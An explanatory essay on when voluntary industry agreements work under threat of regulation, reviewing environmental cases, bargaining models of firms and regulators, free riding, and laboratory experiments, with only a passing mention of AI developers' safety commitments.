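# When voluntary industry commitments work under the threat of regulation, and how AI developers' commitments compare

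## What voluntary agreements are and how to tell whether they worked

In a voluntary agreement, firms commit to serving a public goal without being legally required to do so. Chemical producers have promised safer plants, oil companies cleaner petrol, and battery makers a recycling scheme. Since 2023, AI developers have made safety commitments to governments. Governments often accept such promises instead of passing a law, though they may keep a law in reserve in case the promises fail.

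Most of the evidence on whether voluntary agreements work comes from environmental policy, where European governments and industries turned to them in the 1990s. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, reported an inventory of more than 300 agreements negotiated between governments and industry, two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands.

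### Who writes the terms

Researchers commonly distinguish three forms of voluntary agreement.

In a unilateral commitment, firms or their trade association write the terms alone, including the targets and how to check them. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry began in 1984 and which has since spread to more than 30 countries. Since 1993, each Canadian plant has been assessed by a team made up of two people from elsewhere in the industry and two from outside it, one of them a local resident. This is unusually thorough, as Börkey and Lévêque found that most unilateral commitments set no numerical target and do not provide for monitoring or penalties.

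In a negotiated agreement, a government bargains over the terms with firms or their association. Industry accepts a target and a timetable, and the government usually promises not to introduce a new law or tax unless industry misses the target. Whether the agreement is legally binding depends on the country. In a sample that Börkey and Lévêque cite, 90% of Dutch agreements were legally binding and 97% of German ones were not, because German constitutional law does not allow the government to sign them.

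In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the terms and each firm decides whether to join. One example is the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which the European Union has run since 1993. To register, a firm must adopt an environmental policy, review its sites, set up a programme of improvements and have all of this examined from outside the firm. It may then advertise that it takes part.

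Not every study covers all three. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) reviews 47 papers on 36 agreements, on subjects from tobacco advertising to sheep disease. It includes only agreements between government and business, so its findings apply less directly to promises that firms make without a government.

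### What stands behind the promise

Firms can face different consequences for ignoring similar voluntary agreements. When Canadian chemical producers developed Responsible Care, they faced possible new legislation, consumer boycotts and hostile neighbours. French producers adopted a version in 1990, when there had been no recent major accident and no new law was in prospect. The French codes of practice were only recommendations, and firms reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque expected the French version to have little effect on pollution.

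Bryden and colleagues therefore also sort agreements by the strength of their backing. They take these categories from *Voluntary Agreements for Energy Efficiency or GHG Emissions Reduction in Industry* (Price, 2005), a survey of 23 programmes in 18 countries.

- Some agreements have no threat behind them. Under Australia's Greenhouse Challenge, launched in 1995, firms chose their own measures to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and could put a logo on their marketing. Outsiders verified the results, but the scheme had no sanction, meaning a cost imposed on a firm for breaking or refusing an agreement.
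- Others rest on the threat of a future law or tax. In 1997 the Belgian battery industry agreed to collect and recycle used batteries in order to escape a tax. If it missed its targets, the tax would apply the following year and the industry would also owe a fine.
- A last group belongs to a law or tax already in force. Britain introduced a levy on industry's energy use in 2001 and offered an 80% rebate to businesses that agreed to take certain environmental measures. A business that failed to comply lost the rebate for at least two years.

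Every industry sector eligible for the British rebate joined, so it is unclear how voluntary such an agreement is. Price found a similar pattern across countries. Programmes with no threat typically covered less than half of industrial emissions, while several with a threat or a tax covered about 90%.

Some programmes are hard to classify, though. Price lists New Zealand's agreements of 1995 to 2000 among the threatened programmes but elsewhere treats them as completely voluntary. They covered less than half of emissions, so they are an exception to the pattern if they count as threatened. Bryden and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the English food and alcohol pledges of 2011. No minister had threatened a specific law, but many of those involved understood that legislation was an option, and the reviewers placed the pledges in the threatened group.

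The background threat is the law, tax or other measure that firms expect if they don't make an agreement or don't keep it. The threat is credible if firms believe the government is able and willing to carry it out.

### Why choose an agreement over a law

Governments mostly hope that an agreement will be quicker and cheaper than legislation. Japanese officials dealing with serious pollution expected legislation to be slow, because it would have to satisfy businesses, residents and several levels of government. Sometimes a government also knows too little to write a good law. Germany had evidence that acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some foods, might cause cancer, but not enough data to set legal limits, so it agreed with producers on a gradual reduction. In Italy an agreement with the leading oil company showed what refineries could achieve, and the government later imposed the same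 targets on other companies by law.

Voluntary agreements may save less money than hoped, and one strong enough to change what firms do may be no cheaper than a law. Bryden and colleagues cite a Chilean agreement that cost the government little to prepare and run, but not substantially less than a new regulation would have. Barth, Brau and colleagues, in *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, add that agreements achieve more when a public agency monitors and enforces them, which also costs money.

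Firms often join voluntary agreements to avoid something stricter. French carmakers accepted the cost of an agreement on scrapped vehicles because the alternative, a tax on new cars, would have cost them much more. Some firms join for the publicity, or to get credit for work they have already begun.

Barth and colleagues describe two ways a firm can gain by preventing a law. It may get a lower target, which saves it money but leaves the public worse off. Or it may accept the same target, or a higher one, in return for the freedom to meet it in the cheapest way, where a law might have required particular equipment. Both sides can gain from the second bargain.

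Government officials can find it hard to tell the two apart. An OECD guide to environmental policy points out that companies know much better than officials how pollution in their industry is likely to change. They can use that knowledge to negotiate a low target that they would have met anyway.

### Four meanings of success

People who call an agreement a success may mean that its target was ambitious, that the firms met it, that the firms did more than they would have without the agreement, or that the result was as good as a law would have produced. An agreement can meet some of these standards without meeting others.

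Whether a target is ambitious depends less on its size than on how far it goes beyond the baseline, meaning what the firms would have done without the agreement. In March 1995 German industry promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions or its energy use per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005. It later changed this to a full 20% from 1990 levels. *Voluntary Approaches*, a late-1990s policy brief from the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, reports that industry had already achieved 80% of the promised reduction when it announced the target, mainly because East German industry was restructured after 1990. The target also required improvement of only 1.2% a year, while German energy efficiency had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993. Industry replied that further gains were becoming harder to find, which is a fair objection to extending an old trend.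 But a separate study of the technology available in each branch found the target less ambitious than business as usual everywhere except in tiles and glass.

Checking whether firms met the target is easier, provided the target is clear. Bryden and colleagues describe a Canadian agreement on vehicle emissions that rested on a forecast of performance. Depending on how one measured the starting point, the carmakers could have met the target without doing anything new.

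The additional effect is the difference between what happened under the agreement and the baseline. Suppose an industry emits 100 units of a pollutant, and new equipment would have brought this down to 85 without the agreement. The industry promises to reach 90 and gets to 84. It has beaten its target by six units, but the agreement reduced emissions by only one.

Real cases are harder because nobody observes the baseline. The usual method is to compare firms that joined with firms that did not. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, warns that the best performers are often the ones that join, so they might have done better even without an agreement. It adds that few studies had dealt with this problem. According to Price, the Netherlands' long-term agreements on industrial energy efficiency delivered an improvement of 22.3% between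 1989 and 2000, against a goal of 20%. Yet a study that the IPCC cites credited the agreements and their supporting policies with only 25% to 50% of the energy savings in Dutch manufacturing, so at least half of the savings would probably have happened anyway.

An agreement can have an additional effect and still achieve less than the law the government gave up for it. In return for the German climate pledge, the federal government held back two planned regulations, on waste heat and energy audits. The pledge covered about 70% of industrial energy use, while regulation or an energy tax could have covered all of it. The regulations might not have cut emissions further, though, because officials could have written them weakly or enforced them badly. A fair evaluation compares an agreement with a law that the government could actually have passed and enforced.

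Bryden and colleagues found very little evidence on whether agreements do better or worse than compulsion. They report one modelling study of a Danish scheme, which estimated that agreements combined with a tax rebate had probably saved more energy than the full tax would have. This is encouraging for agreements, but the result comes from a model, and the scheme already had a tax behind it. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* is less favourable overall and concludes that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches is "often questionable".

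### The Tucson living-wage pledge

A small American scheme shows how widely results on the four tests can differ. In 1999 the mayor of Tucson, Arizona, invited local businesses to pledge to pay their workers a living wage, roughly what a household needs to support itself, and let those that signed use a logo in their marketing. Bryden and colleagues, citing a survey of employers by Grant and Trautner (*Employer opinions on living wage initiatives*, 2004), report that 111 of 18,632 eligible businesses joined and that 99.4% of the participants' employees already earned the wage.

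The target was ambitious for Tucson as a whole, where 40% of jobs paid less than a living wage. But the businesses that signed had nearly met it when they joined, so they had little left to do, and a report on their compliance would have looked excellent.

The pledge's additional effect was tiny. About 0.6% of eligible businesses took part, and only about 0.6% of the participants' workers stood to get a raise. The pledge might have discouraged some signatories from cutting pay later, but most had already chosen to pay the wage before they were asked to. Employers with low-paid staff stayed out and faced no consequences. The publicity was also disappointing, because the promised list of participants never appeared.

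In September 1999 the city passed a living wage law, but only for its own contractors. According to the City of Tucson's *Living Wage* page, they must pay a living wage for work they do for the city on city property. A law covering every employer would have applied to the 40% of jobs that fell short, a reach the pledge could not match. Such a law might also have eliminated some of those jobs, so its net benefit is uncertain.

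### Three conditions to test

Clear goals, close monitoring and a credible threat come up repeatedly in explanations of why some agreements do better than Tucson's. Bryden and colleagues recommend all three. Each plausibly helps, but their effects are hard to separate because governments that threaten a law often add better monitoring and larger rewards at the same time.

Clear goals might matter because nobody can hold a firm to a promise if its meaning is open to endless dispute. Close monitoring, preferably with independent verification (checking by a body the firm does not control), might matter because it is easier to claim progress than to make it. A credible threat of regulation might matter because a firm that expects a costly law if it falls short has a reason to do more than would otherwise be profitable.

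## Economic models of bargaining under a threatened law

When a company might face a costly law and the government might fail to pass it, both have a reason to settle. Economists have modeled when the two sides will reach an agreement and whether that agreement leaves the public better off.

Most later work starts from Segerson and Miceli's model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), and de Vries calls it the seminal contribution in *On Coordination of Abatement* (2011). In the model's simplest form, one firm and one regulator negotiate over abatement, the amount by which the firm reduces its pollution below the baseline.

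1. The regulator and the firm try to agree on an amount of abatement, *a*.
2. If they agree, the firm delivers *a* and the regulator doesn't seek a law.
3. If they fail, the legislature passes a law requiring abatement *L* with probability *p*. Otherwise there is no law and the firm does nothing.

The firm compares the cost of the deal with the cost it can expect if talks fail. It accepts if:

voluntary cost of *a* ≤ *p* × cost of *L* under the law

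The regulator cares about the net benefit to society, meaning the value of cleaner air or water minus what the firm spends. It accepts if:

net benefit of *a* ≥ *p* × net benefit of *L* under the law

A deal is possible if some amount of abatement satisfies both conditions. Abatement may cost less under an agreement than under a law, because the firm can choose its own methods.

### A worked example

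Suppose each unit of abatement is worth $20 million to the public. Abating *a* units costs the firm *a*² million dollars under an agreement and 1.25*a*² million under a law, so each unit costs more than the last. The law would require 10 units, which would be worth $200 million to the public and cost the firm $125 million, for a net benefit of $75 million.

If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the firm will pay an average of $62.5 million if it refuses a deal. It will therefore accept a deal of up to 7.91 units, which would cost it the same amount. Waiting for the law gives the regulator an average net benefit of $37.5 million, the same as it would get from an agreement on 2.09 units. Any deal between 2.09 and 7.91 units leaves neither side worse off than waiting.

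| Chance of the law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts | Average abatement from waiting for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 units | 3.54 units | 1 unit |
| 50% | 2.09 units | 7.91 units | 5 units |
| 80% | 3.68 units | 10 units | 8 units |

There is room for a deal at every level of threat in the table. Segerson and Miceli showed in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) that this is always so with a single firm. In the example, this is partly because abatement is cheaper under an agreement, but a deal would be possible without that saving. If the law had a 50% chance of passing and abatement cost *a*² either way, the range would still run from 2.93 to 7.07 units. Because costs rise steeply, five units for certain cost the firm $25 million, while an even chance of ten units or none costs it $50 million on average for the same average abatement.

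When the law is more likely, both ends of the range rise, so abatement generally increases. At a voluntary cost of *a*², the best amount for society is 10 units, and the firm won't agree to that much unless the chance of the law is at least 80%. Segerson and Miceli likewise concluded, in general terms, that a strong enough threat makes the best outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why bargaining power matters

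Both sides could accept many different deals, and which one they reach depends on who bargains better. In the example, a regulator that bargains badly gets 3.68 units when the law has an 80% chance of passing, while one that bargains well gets 3.54 units when the chance is only 10%. A government that bargains badly can therefore lose almost all the benefit of a much stronger threat.

A deal can also bring less abatement than waiting. With a 50% chance of the law, waiting brings five units on average, but a weak regulator would settle for 2.09 units. The firm would then save about $58 million in expected costs, and the people living with the pollution would lose about $58 million in expected benefits. The regulator would be indifferent between the deal and waiting because it values a dollar saved by the firm the same as a dollar of benefit to the public.

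At five units, the firm and the regulator each gain $37.5 million compared with waiting. Abatement falls below five units if the firm gets more of the gain than the regulator, and rises above five if it gets less. At the other probabilities in the table, the two sides also gain equally when the deal matches the average abatement from waiting. This exact match depends on each unit being worth the same to the public, but the more general point doesn't. Even if the law were certain to pass, this regulator would accept five units instead of ten, because the lower cost to the firm would make up for the lost benefit.

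All of this assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society and therefore never signs a deal that is worse than waiting. Hansen (1997) dropped that assumption in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*. In his model, the government and the legislature can place different values on a clean environment and tax revenue, and the government can use an agreement to stop opposition parties from starting a legislative process.

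Suppose a minister in the example values each unit of abatement at $10 million, half its value to the public. This minister would see the law as a net loss of $25 million and would prefer even an agreement to do nothing to the risk of the law passing. Agreements can therefore reduce social welfare. Hansen found that giving the legislature an effective veto over agreements makes such agreements less likely but doesn't rule them out.

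The same minister would also have trouble making a credible threat. Hansen treats a threat as credible only if the government would want to carry it out when there is no agreement. A firm that knows the minister dislikes the law has little reason to offer much to avoid it, unless other politicians can get the law passed.

### Acting early to head off a law

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the firm can't change the probability that the law passes, but real companies can try to, for example by removing some of the reason for passing it.

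Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled consumers who want stricter rules but find it costly to campaign for them. If the industry reduces its pollution first, consumers have less to gain from campaigning and may decide not to. The industry acts alone in this model, without bargaining. Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using the growth of conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat, and found that it led firms to release less.

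When a law becomes more likely, an industry can sometimes do less voluntarily to prevent it, as Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*. However, some scholars have argued that voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them, as Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*.

In their model, an environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law, which passes with a known probability if it does. The industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough beforehand that the group no longer finds campaigning worthwhile. Doing less wastes money, because the group will campaign anyway.

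Suppose that the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the law is worth to it. If the law has less than a 10% chance of passing, the group stays at home and the industry does nothing. The more interesting cases are these:

- At a 15% chance, the industry can stop the campaign by doing a third of what the law would require. Since costs rise steeply, this costs only about 11% as much as the law would. That is cheaper than a 15% chance of paying the full cost, so the industry acts.
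- At a 50% chance, the industry would have to do 80% of what the law would require, at 64% of the cost. It prefers to take its chances and does nothing.
- At a 90% chance, it would have to do 89% of what the law would require, at 79% of the cost. This is cheaper than a near-certain law, so it acts again.

Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue which slowly becomes more pressing could therefore see some early voluntary action, then a quiet period, and then a second burst. The quiet period isn't necessarily bad for the environment. If a campaign has a 50% chance of getting the law passed, the group campaigns, and abatement is on average half of what the law requires. At a 15% chance, the industry would voluntarily do a third.

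Uncertainty about the group's costs can also raise or lower the industry's voluntary effort. Lyon and Maxwell ran simulations in which the law had a 90% chance of passing if the group campaigned. When campaigning was expensive on average, greater uncertainty about its cost raised the industry's effort from about 64% to 74% of the law's requirement, because the industry guarded against a group that could campaign cheaply. When campaigning was cheap on average, stopping such a group would have cost the industry too much, so greater uncertainty lowered its effort from about 90% to 78%.

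The industry in the model can act voluntarily without a visible threat, but it still acts only because it fears a law. The results also depend on the industry being unable to reverse its abatement. If it could quietly do so once the group lost interest, the group would have less reason to stay out of politics.

### Lobbying against the law

An industry can also fight a law directly. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy to limit climate change. Business lobbyists had begun organising against it before Clinton took office, and by June the White House had withdrawn the proposal. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

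Lyon and Maxwell (2000) describe this episode in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. They spoke to current and former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and none mentioned regulatory threats as important in creating the agency's voluntary programmes. Companies such as Johnson & Johnson joined for technical advice, software and similar benefits. The plan aimed to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but the country missed that target.

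Lyon and Maxwell built a model in which a tax becomes less likely to pass as the losses it would impose on industry rise. If the tax fails, the regulator can still offer firms a subsidy for cleaner technology. This kind of voluntary programme differs from an agreement that firms sign to avoid a law, because the government adopts it as a weak substitute after the threatened tax has failed.

Glachant modeled lobbying over a law that is still only a threat. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003) models environmental and industry lobbies competing over whether the law passes. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004), the law is certain to pass if the regulator asks for it, but the firm can weaken it by contributing to a legislator's election campaign. The legislator values both contributions and public welfare,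 and the firm pays just enough to make a weaker law acceptable to the legislator.

The earlier example illustrates this if abatement now costs *a*² under both the agreement and the law. The best law would require 10 units. If the legislator gives public welfare a weight of 0.6 and contributions a weight of 0.4, the firm will contribute $24 million to get the requirement lowered to six units. Meeting that requirement costs another $36 million, so the law costs the firm $60 million in total.

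To avoid this, the firm would accept an agreement of up to 7.75 units, which also costs $60 million. The regulator would accept anything above the six units the law would bring. So any deal both sides accept is better for the public than the law, even though none reaches 10 units. Some of the money that would have gone into lobbying can go into abatement instead.

Glachant proved that this holds generally in his model, provided the firm keeps its promise. He also assumed that the regulator is honest and can't be lobbied. If the firm could lobby the regulator as easily as the legislator, there would be no reason to expect the agreement to be stricter than the law.

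### Promises that a firm can break

Most voluntary agreements aren't legally binding, so Glachant next let the firm in the model break its promise. The regulator can then respond only by seeking the law after all, which takes time. The firm cares less about a later cost than about one it must pay today.

If the firm values a future dollar at 50 cents, it counts the law's future cost of $60 million as $30 million when deciding whether to break the agreement. It will therefore keep a promise of at most 5.48 units. The law would require six units, so the regulator should go straight to the law. If the firm instead values a future dollar at 80 cents, it will keep a promise of up to 6.93 units, and an agreement can do better than the law.

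The firm is willing to sign in both cases, and it would sign a promise of any size, because even an agreement it intends to break delays the law. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the signature about whether the firm will comply. In Glachant's full model, the regulator also doesn't know how much the firm cares about future costs, so it may have to choose between a modest promise the firm will certainly keep and a larger one it might break.

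A legislature that resists lobbying would pass a stricter law, which punishes a broken promise more severely but also makes the law more attractive than an agreement. If the legislature puts a weight of 0.9 on public welfare and a future dollar is worth 80 cents today, the law would require nine units of abatement, while the firm would keep a promise of at most 8.49. If the weight is 0.2, the law would require only two units and the firm would keep a promise of up to four. An agreement can then bring twice as much abatement as the law, though still far less than the ideal of ten.

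Glachant's main result in a later version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, is that such agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future. This is a weak endorsement, because it favours agreements where the law would be poor. It also means that one can't judge an agreement by its target alone, since a target that looks weak may still be stricter than anything the legislature would pass.

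### When good behaviour weakens the threat

Companies often improve their conduct before negotiations begin. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) found that this can leave the public worse off.

This model starts from the fact that a regulator must gather evidence, answer objections and persuade legislators to get a law passed, which takes time away from other problems. In the model, more effort makes a law more likely, and the regulator works harder when the law would achieve more. If the firm has already made some improvements, the law would achieve less, so the regulator puts in less effort and the threat of a law is weaker before negotiations begin.

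In the version of the example where abatement always costs *a*², the law would require 10 units and have a net benefit of $100 million. Suppose that giving the law a 50% chance of passing costs the regulator $25 million in effort, and that this cost rises with the square of the probability. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator's best choice is a 50% chance. A regulator who bargains well can then get the firm to agree to 7.1 units.

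Now suppose the firm first abates 3.5 units on its own, which is about the best amount for the firm. The law would then add only $42 million in net benefit, and the regulator's best choice is a 21% chance of the law passing. The most the firm will accept in an agreement falls to 5.5 units. Its early action saves it money but lowers the net benefit to society from $91 million to $80 million.

If the regulator could only seek a law, not make agreements, the same early action would benefit society. It would guarantee some abatement even if the law failed, and it would save the regulator some effort. In the example, the expected benefit minus the cost of the regulator's effort would rise from $25 million to $62 million.

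This led Fleckinger and Glachant to ask whether governments would be better off without the power to make agreements. Their answer is that it depends on bargaining power, as the example shows:

| | Regulator can make agreements | Regulator can only seek a law |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has all the bargaining power | $80 million | $62 million |
| Firm has all the bargaining power | $25 million | $62 million |

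A firm with all the bargaining power doesn't act early, because it expects to get a very good deal in negotiations. Banning agreements between firms and the regulator would give it a reason to act early and would help the public. If the regulator is the stronger bargainer, a ban would do harm, because the regulator would lose the chance to negotiate something better than an uncertain law. To work, a ban would have to be binding, since a regulator who has reached the negotiating stage always prefers an agreement to seeking a law.

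The result holds only if the regulator's effort affects whether the law passes. If effort affects only how strict the law is, early action makes no difference to welfare. If the probability of the law passing is fixed, as in Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm has no reason to act early, because doing so costs money and doesn't reduce the threat. The result still holds if the firm also lobbies against the law, and in an extension with several firms.

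The effect of early action on welfare also depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant report that early action improves welfare in a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, where the regulator tries for a tax first and offers a subsidised agreement only if the tax fails. Because the threat of the tax has passed by the time the agreement is made, the firm can't get a better deal by weakening that threat. Fleckinger and Glachant consider the order in their own model more realistic for Europe and Japan, where legislative threats usually drive agreements.

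### What the models leave out

In most of these models, abatement is a single number that both sides can observe, and the regulator knows what it costs. Fleckinger and Glachant count only abatement beyond the improvements that are profitable for the firm anyway, so all abatement in their model is additional. Real regulators often can't tell which improvements would have been profitable anyway. The models therefore assume clear goals and reliable monitoring, which real agreements often lack.

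The models focus less on the government's promise than on the firm's. Segerson and Miceli assume that an agreement is final, but a later government might still pass a law. Delmas and Terlaak (2002), in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, compare the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and point out that firms are unlikely to make an effort if they think a future rule change could destroy its benefits. If a government can easily pass a new law, its threat may therefore be credible, but it may find it harder to convince firms that it will not legislate after an agreement.

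These models also tend to overstate how well the law would work. Lyon and Maxwell (2004) assume that the government enforces it perfectly and at no cost. But a law that is almost certain to pass may put little pressure on firms that expect weak enforcement, because its likely cost to them depends on enforcement as well as on whether it passes.

Firms may act for reasons unrelated to a law, such as attracting customers, staff or investors who care about the environment. Hansen adds that taking part in negotiations might change what firms want, which his own model doesn't allow for. Models built around threats can't show how important these motives are.

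Most of the models also treat an industry as a single firm. When Segerson and Miceli added more firms, they found that free riding can make an agreement less likely, because each firm would like the others to bear the cost of avoiding the law. Manzini (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm most hostile to environmental controls largely determines the result.

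## Free riding within an industry: models and laboratory experiments

When a government threatens a whole industry with a law, a firm that does nothing can still avoid the law if its competitors do enough to satisfy the government. This firm is free riding, because it benefits from the industry's agreement without bearing its cost. If every firm waits for the others, nobody acts and the government passes the law. Models of bargaining with a single firm can't show how likely this is.

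Free riding also occurs in practice. A 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, cited in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms when trade associations were directly involved. The agency thought this might make little difference to pollution but could cause an agreement to collapse.

### Why some firms join anyway

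In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government caps an industry's total emissions. If the industry exceeds the cap, every firm must pay a tax on its emissions, set high enough to bring the total down to the cap. Firms that join a voluntary agreement share the necessary cuts equally, and the others make no cuts.

Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two firms, but their numbers also work for five. Each firm earns $100 if it emits 10 units, and cutting *c* units costs it *c*² dollars. The five firms together emit 50 units, and the government wants 40. A tax of $4 a unit would achieve this, because each firm would earn the most by cutting two units. It would spend $4 on the cuts and $32 on tax for its remaining eight units, leaving it $64.

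To avoid the tax, the firms that join must cut 10 units between them:

| Firms that join | Cut by each member | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 units | $0 | $100 |
| 2 | 5 units | $75 | $100 |
| 3 | 3.3 units | $89 | $100 |
| 4 | 2.5 units | $94 | $100 |
| 5 | 2 units | $96 | – |

One firm won't do this alone, because it would rather pay the tax and keep $64. Two firms will, because each keeps $75.

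A larger agreement wouldn't last. If three firms joined, any of them could leave and earn $100 instead of $89, since the other two would still find it worthwhile to continue. But if a firm leaves a two-member agreement, the agreement collapses and the tax cuts that firm's profit from $75 to $64. Outsiders have no reason to join either. Dawson and Segerson prove that an agreement that meets the target always settles at the smallest group whose members do at least as well as under the tax.

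So two firms do all the work, and the other three earn a third more. Each member would like to swap places with an outsider but can't make another firm take its place. The model doesn't determine which two firms join.

In this model, the industry still meets its target despite free riding, but the cuts cost more. The two members spend $50 in total on cuts that would have cost $20 if all five firms had shared them. The industry still prefers the agreement because it avoids $160 in tax.

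McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, give a formula for the smallest group in a simplified version of the model:

smallest group = *n* × √(*t* / (2*b* − *t*))

Here *n* is the number of firms, *t* is the tax and *b* is the tax at which a firm would stop emitting altogether. In the example *b* is $20, so the formula gives 1.67, and at least two firms would have to join. To halve emissions, the government would need a tax of $10, and at least three firms would have to join. For an 80% cut, it would need a tax of $16, and all five would have to join. More firms can therefore free ride when the target is modest than when it is strict.

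The result also depends on the type of law. Suppose the government threatened to make each firm cut two units, without any tax. Each firm would then earn $96 under the law, and only an agreement with all five members could match that. No firm could free ride, but the firms would also gain nothing by making an agreement. In this model, members are willing to make other firms' share of the cuts because they want to avoid a large tax bill.

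The five firms could also fail to reach an agreement. If no firm expects another to join, none will act alone and all five will pay the tax. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms might be expected to avoid this, since they would all do better with an agreement.

A government can prevent free riding by penalising only the firms that do not join. In an earlier version of the paper, Dawson and Segerson (2000) note that some programmes work this way. Britain's rebate on its energy levy worked similarly.

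### When members pay for enforcement

Dawson and Segerson assume that members keep their promises. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, members can cheat, and they pay an independent enforcer to audit them at random and fine those that emit too much.

In their model, the total cost of enforcement is the same however many firms join. When fewer firms join, the enforcer needs fewer audits to have a given chance of catching each cheat. But each member has promised a bigger cut and is more tempted to cheat, so the enforcer has to audit each one more often.

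If enforcement cost $40 in the five-firm example, each firm in a two-member agreement would pay $20 and keep only $55, less than the $64 it would keep under the tax. With three members, each would keep about $76, so the agreement needs three members instead of two and has one fewer free rider. If enforcement cost more than $160, even an agreement among all five firms would leave them worse off than the tax.

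McEvoy and Stranlund conclude that agreements are harder to form when members pay for enforcement, but have more members when they do form. Such an agreement can also cost society less than a tax, but only if the industry's enforcer is much better at enforcement than the government. In the example, the three members' cuts cost $13 more than the same total cut under the tax. The industry spends $40 on enforcement, so the agreement is cheaper overall only if the government would have to spend more than $53 enforcing the tax. An industry might have such an advantage if, for example, its trade association could expel cheats.

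### When nobody can see who polluted

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total pollution but can't tell who caused it, as when fertiliser runs off many farms into one lake. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study a threat designed for this case. If pollution in the lake exceeds the target, every farmer must from then on pay a tax on the total pollution above a cutoff.

The cutoff has to be lower than the target. If they were the same, a farmer could do nothing in the first year, help meet the target once the tax was in force, and never pay any tax. Segerson and Wu show that, for a single farmer to meet the target voluntarily, the cutoff must satisfy:

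cutoff ≤ target − (interest rate × yearly cost of the cuts ÷ tax per unit)

Suppose the cuts cost a farmer $1,000 a year, the tax is $50 a unit and the interest rate is 5%. The cutoff must then be at least one unit below the target. With a gap of one unit, a farmer who skipped the first year's cuts would save $1,000 but owe $50 a year forever, which is worth $1,000 today.

With several farmers, a low cutoff makes the tax so costly that some would do more than their share to avoid it, which allows others to do less. The farmers may also all do nothing if none would find it worthwhile to meet the target alone.

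Segerson and Wu show that the regulator can solve both problems by also taxing the first year's pollution and setting the cutoff equal to the target. Farmers then gain nothing by delaying and have no reason to do more than their share. But a tax on past pollution might be hard to collect, and it would remove much of the political appeal of a voluntary approach.

### Threatened taxes in the laboratory

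Suter, Vossler and colleagues tested such threats at Cornell University in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2006). Participants had all taken at least one economics class and earned about $20 each for roughly an hour.

Participants played in groups of six, each representing a firm that earned the most by emitting 20 units. The group's target was 72 units instead of the usual 120, so each player's share was a cut of eight units, which cost the player about 10 cents. If the group missed the target, all six paid a tax for the next three rounds on the group's total emissions above a threshold.

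The threshold was 66 units in one version and 50 in another. If the group emitted 72 units in each of the three rounds, the tax would cost each player 64 cents with the higher threshold and $2.36 with the lower one. Cutting eight units was therefore much cheaper than the tax, but only if the others also cut enough. In a third version, the threshold fell by one unit for each unit the group had missed the target by, so it made sense to cut emissions even if nobody else did. A fourth version combined the threshold of 50 with up to five minutes of discussion before some rounds.

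After five rounds without any policy, each group played 18 rounds under the threat. Four groups played each version:

| Threatened tax | Rounds in which each group met the target voluntarily | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 66 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Threshold of 50 | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 5.75 |
| Threshold that depended on the miss | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 3.5 |
| Threshold of 50, with discussion | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 17 |

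These numbers slightly understate how well the groups did, because every miss led to three rounds of tax. A group that always missed had only five chances to meet the target. Even so, eight of the 12 groups that couldn't talk never met it.

Most players in these groups were willing to do their share at first. In the first round under the threat, 58 of 72 cut their emissions by at least eight units. But a few players who don't cut enough can make the group miss its target. If each of six players has an 80% chance of doing their share, all six will do so only about a quarter of the time. With the threshold of 66, players also became discouraged, and average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half of the game to 17.3 in the second.

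Suter and colleagues suspect that most players who cut too little had misunderstood the payoffs. Even in the version where cutting made sense whatever the others did, four of 24 players cut too little in the first round. The groups that met the target shared the work almost equally, with little sign of the lopsided agreements in the models.

Discussion made a large difference, even though players weren't allowed to make threats or pay each other. Groups that could talk missed the target only once, when someone typed the wrong number. They achieved 98% of the possible gain to society, compared with 82% for groups that faced a tax from the start and couldn't talk. But earlier experiments had found that talking also greatly improves results under a tax, so the difference isn't all due to the agreement.

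Without discussion, groups under a threat achieved between 75% and 82% of the possible gain. Some of that gain came from rounds in which they were paying the tax, so that part isn't evidence that the voluntary approach worked.

The published version, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), concludes that communication and the severity of the tax are both critical. The 2006 results provide much stronger evidence for communication than for severity. The lower threshold's better average depends heavily on the one group that met the target in all 18 rounds.

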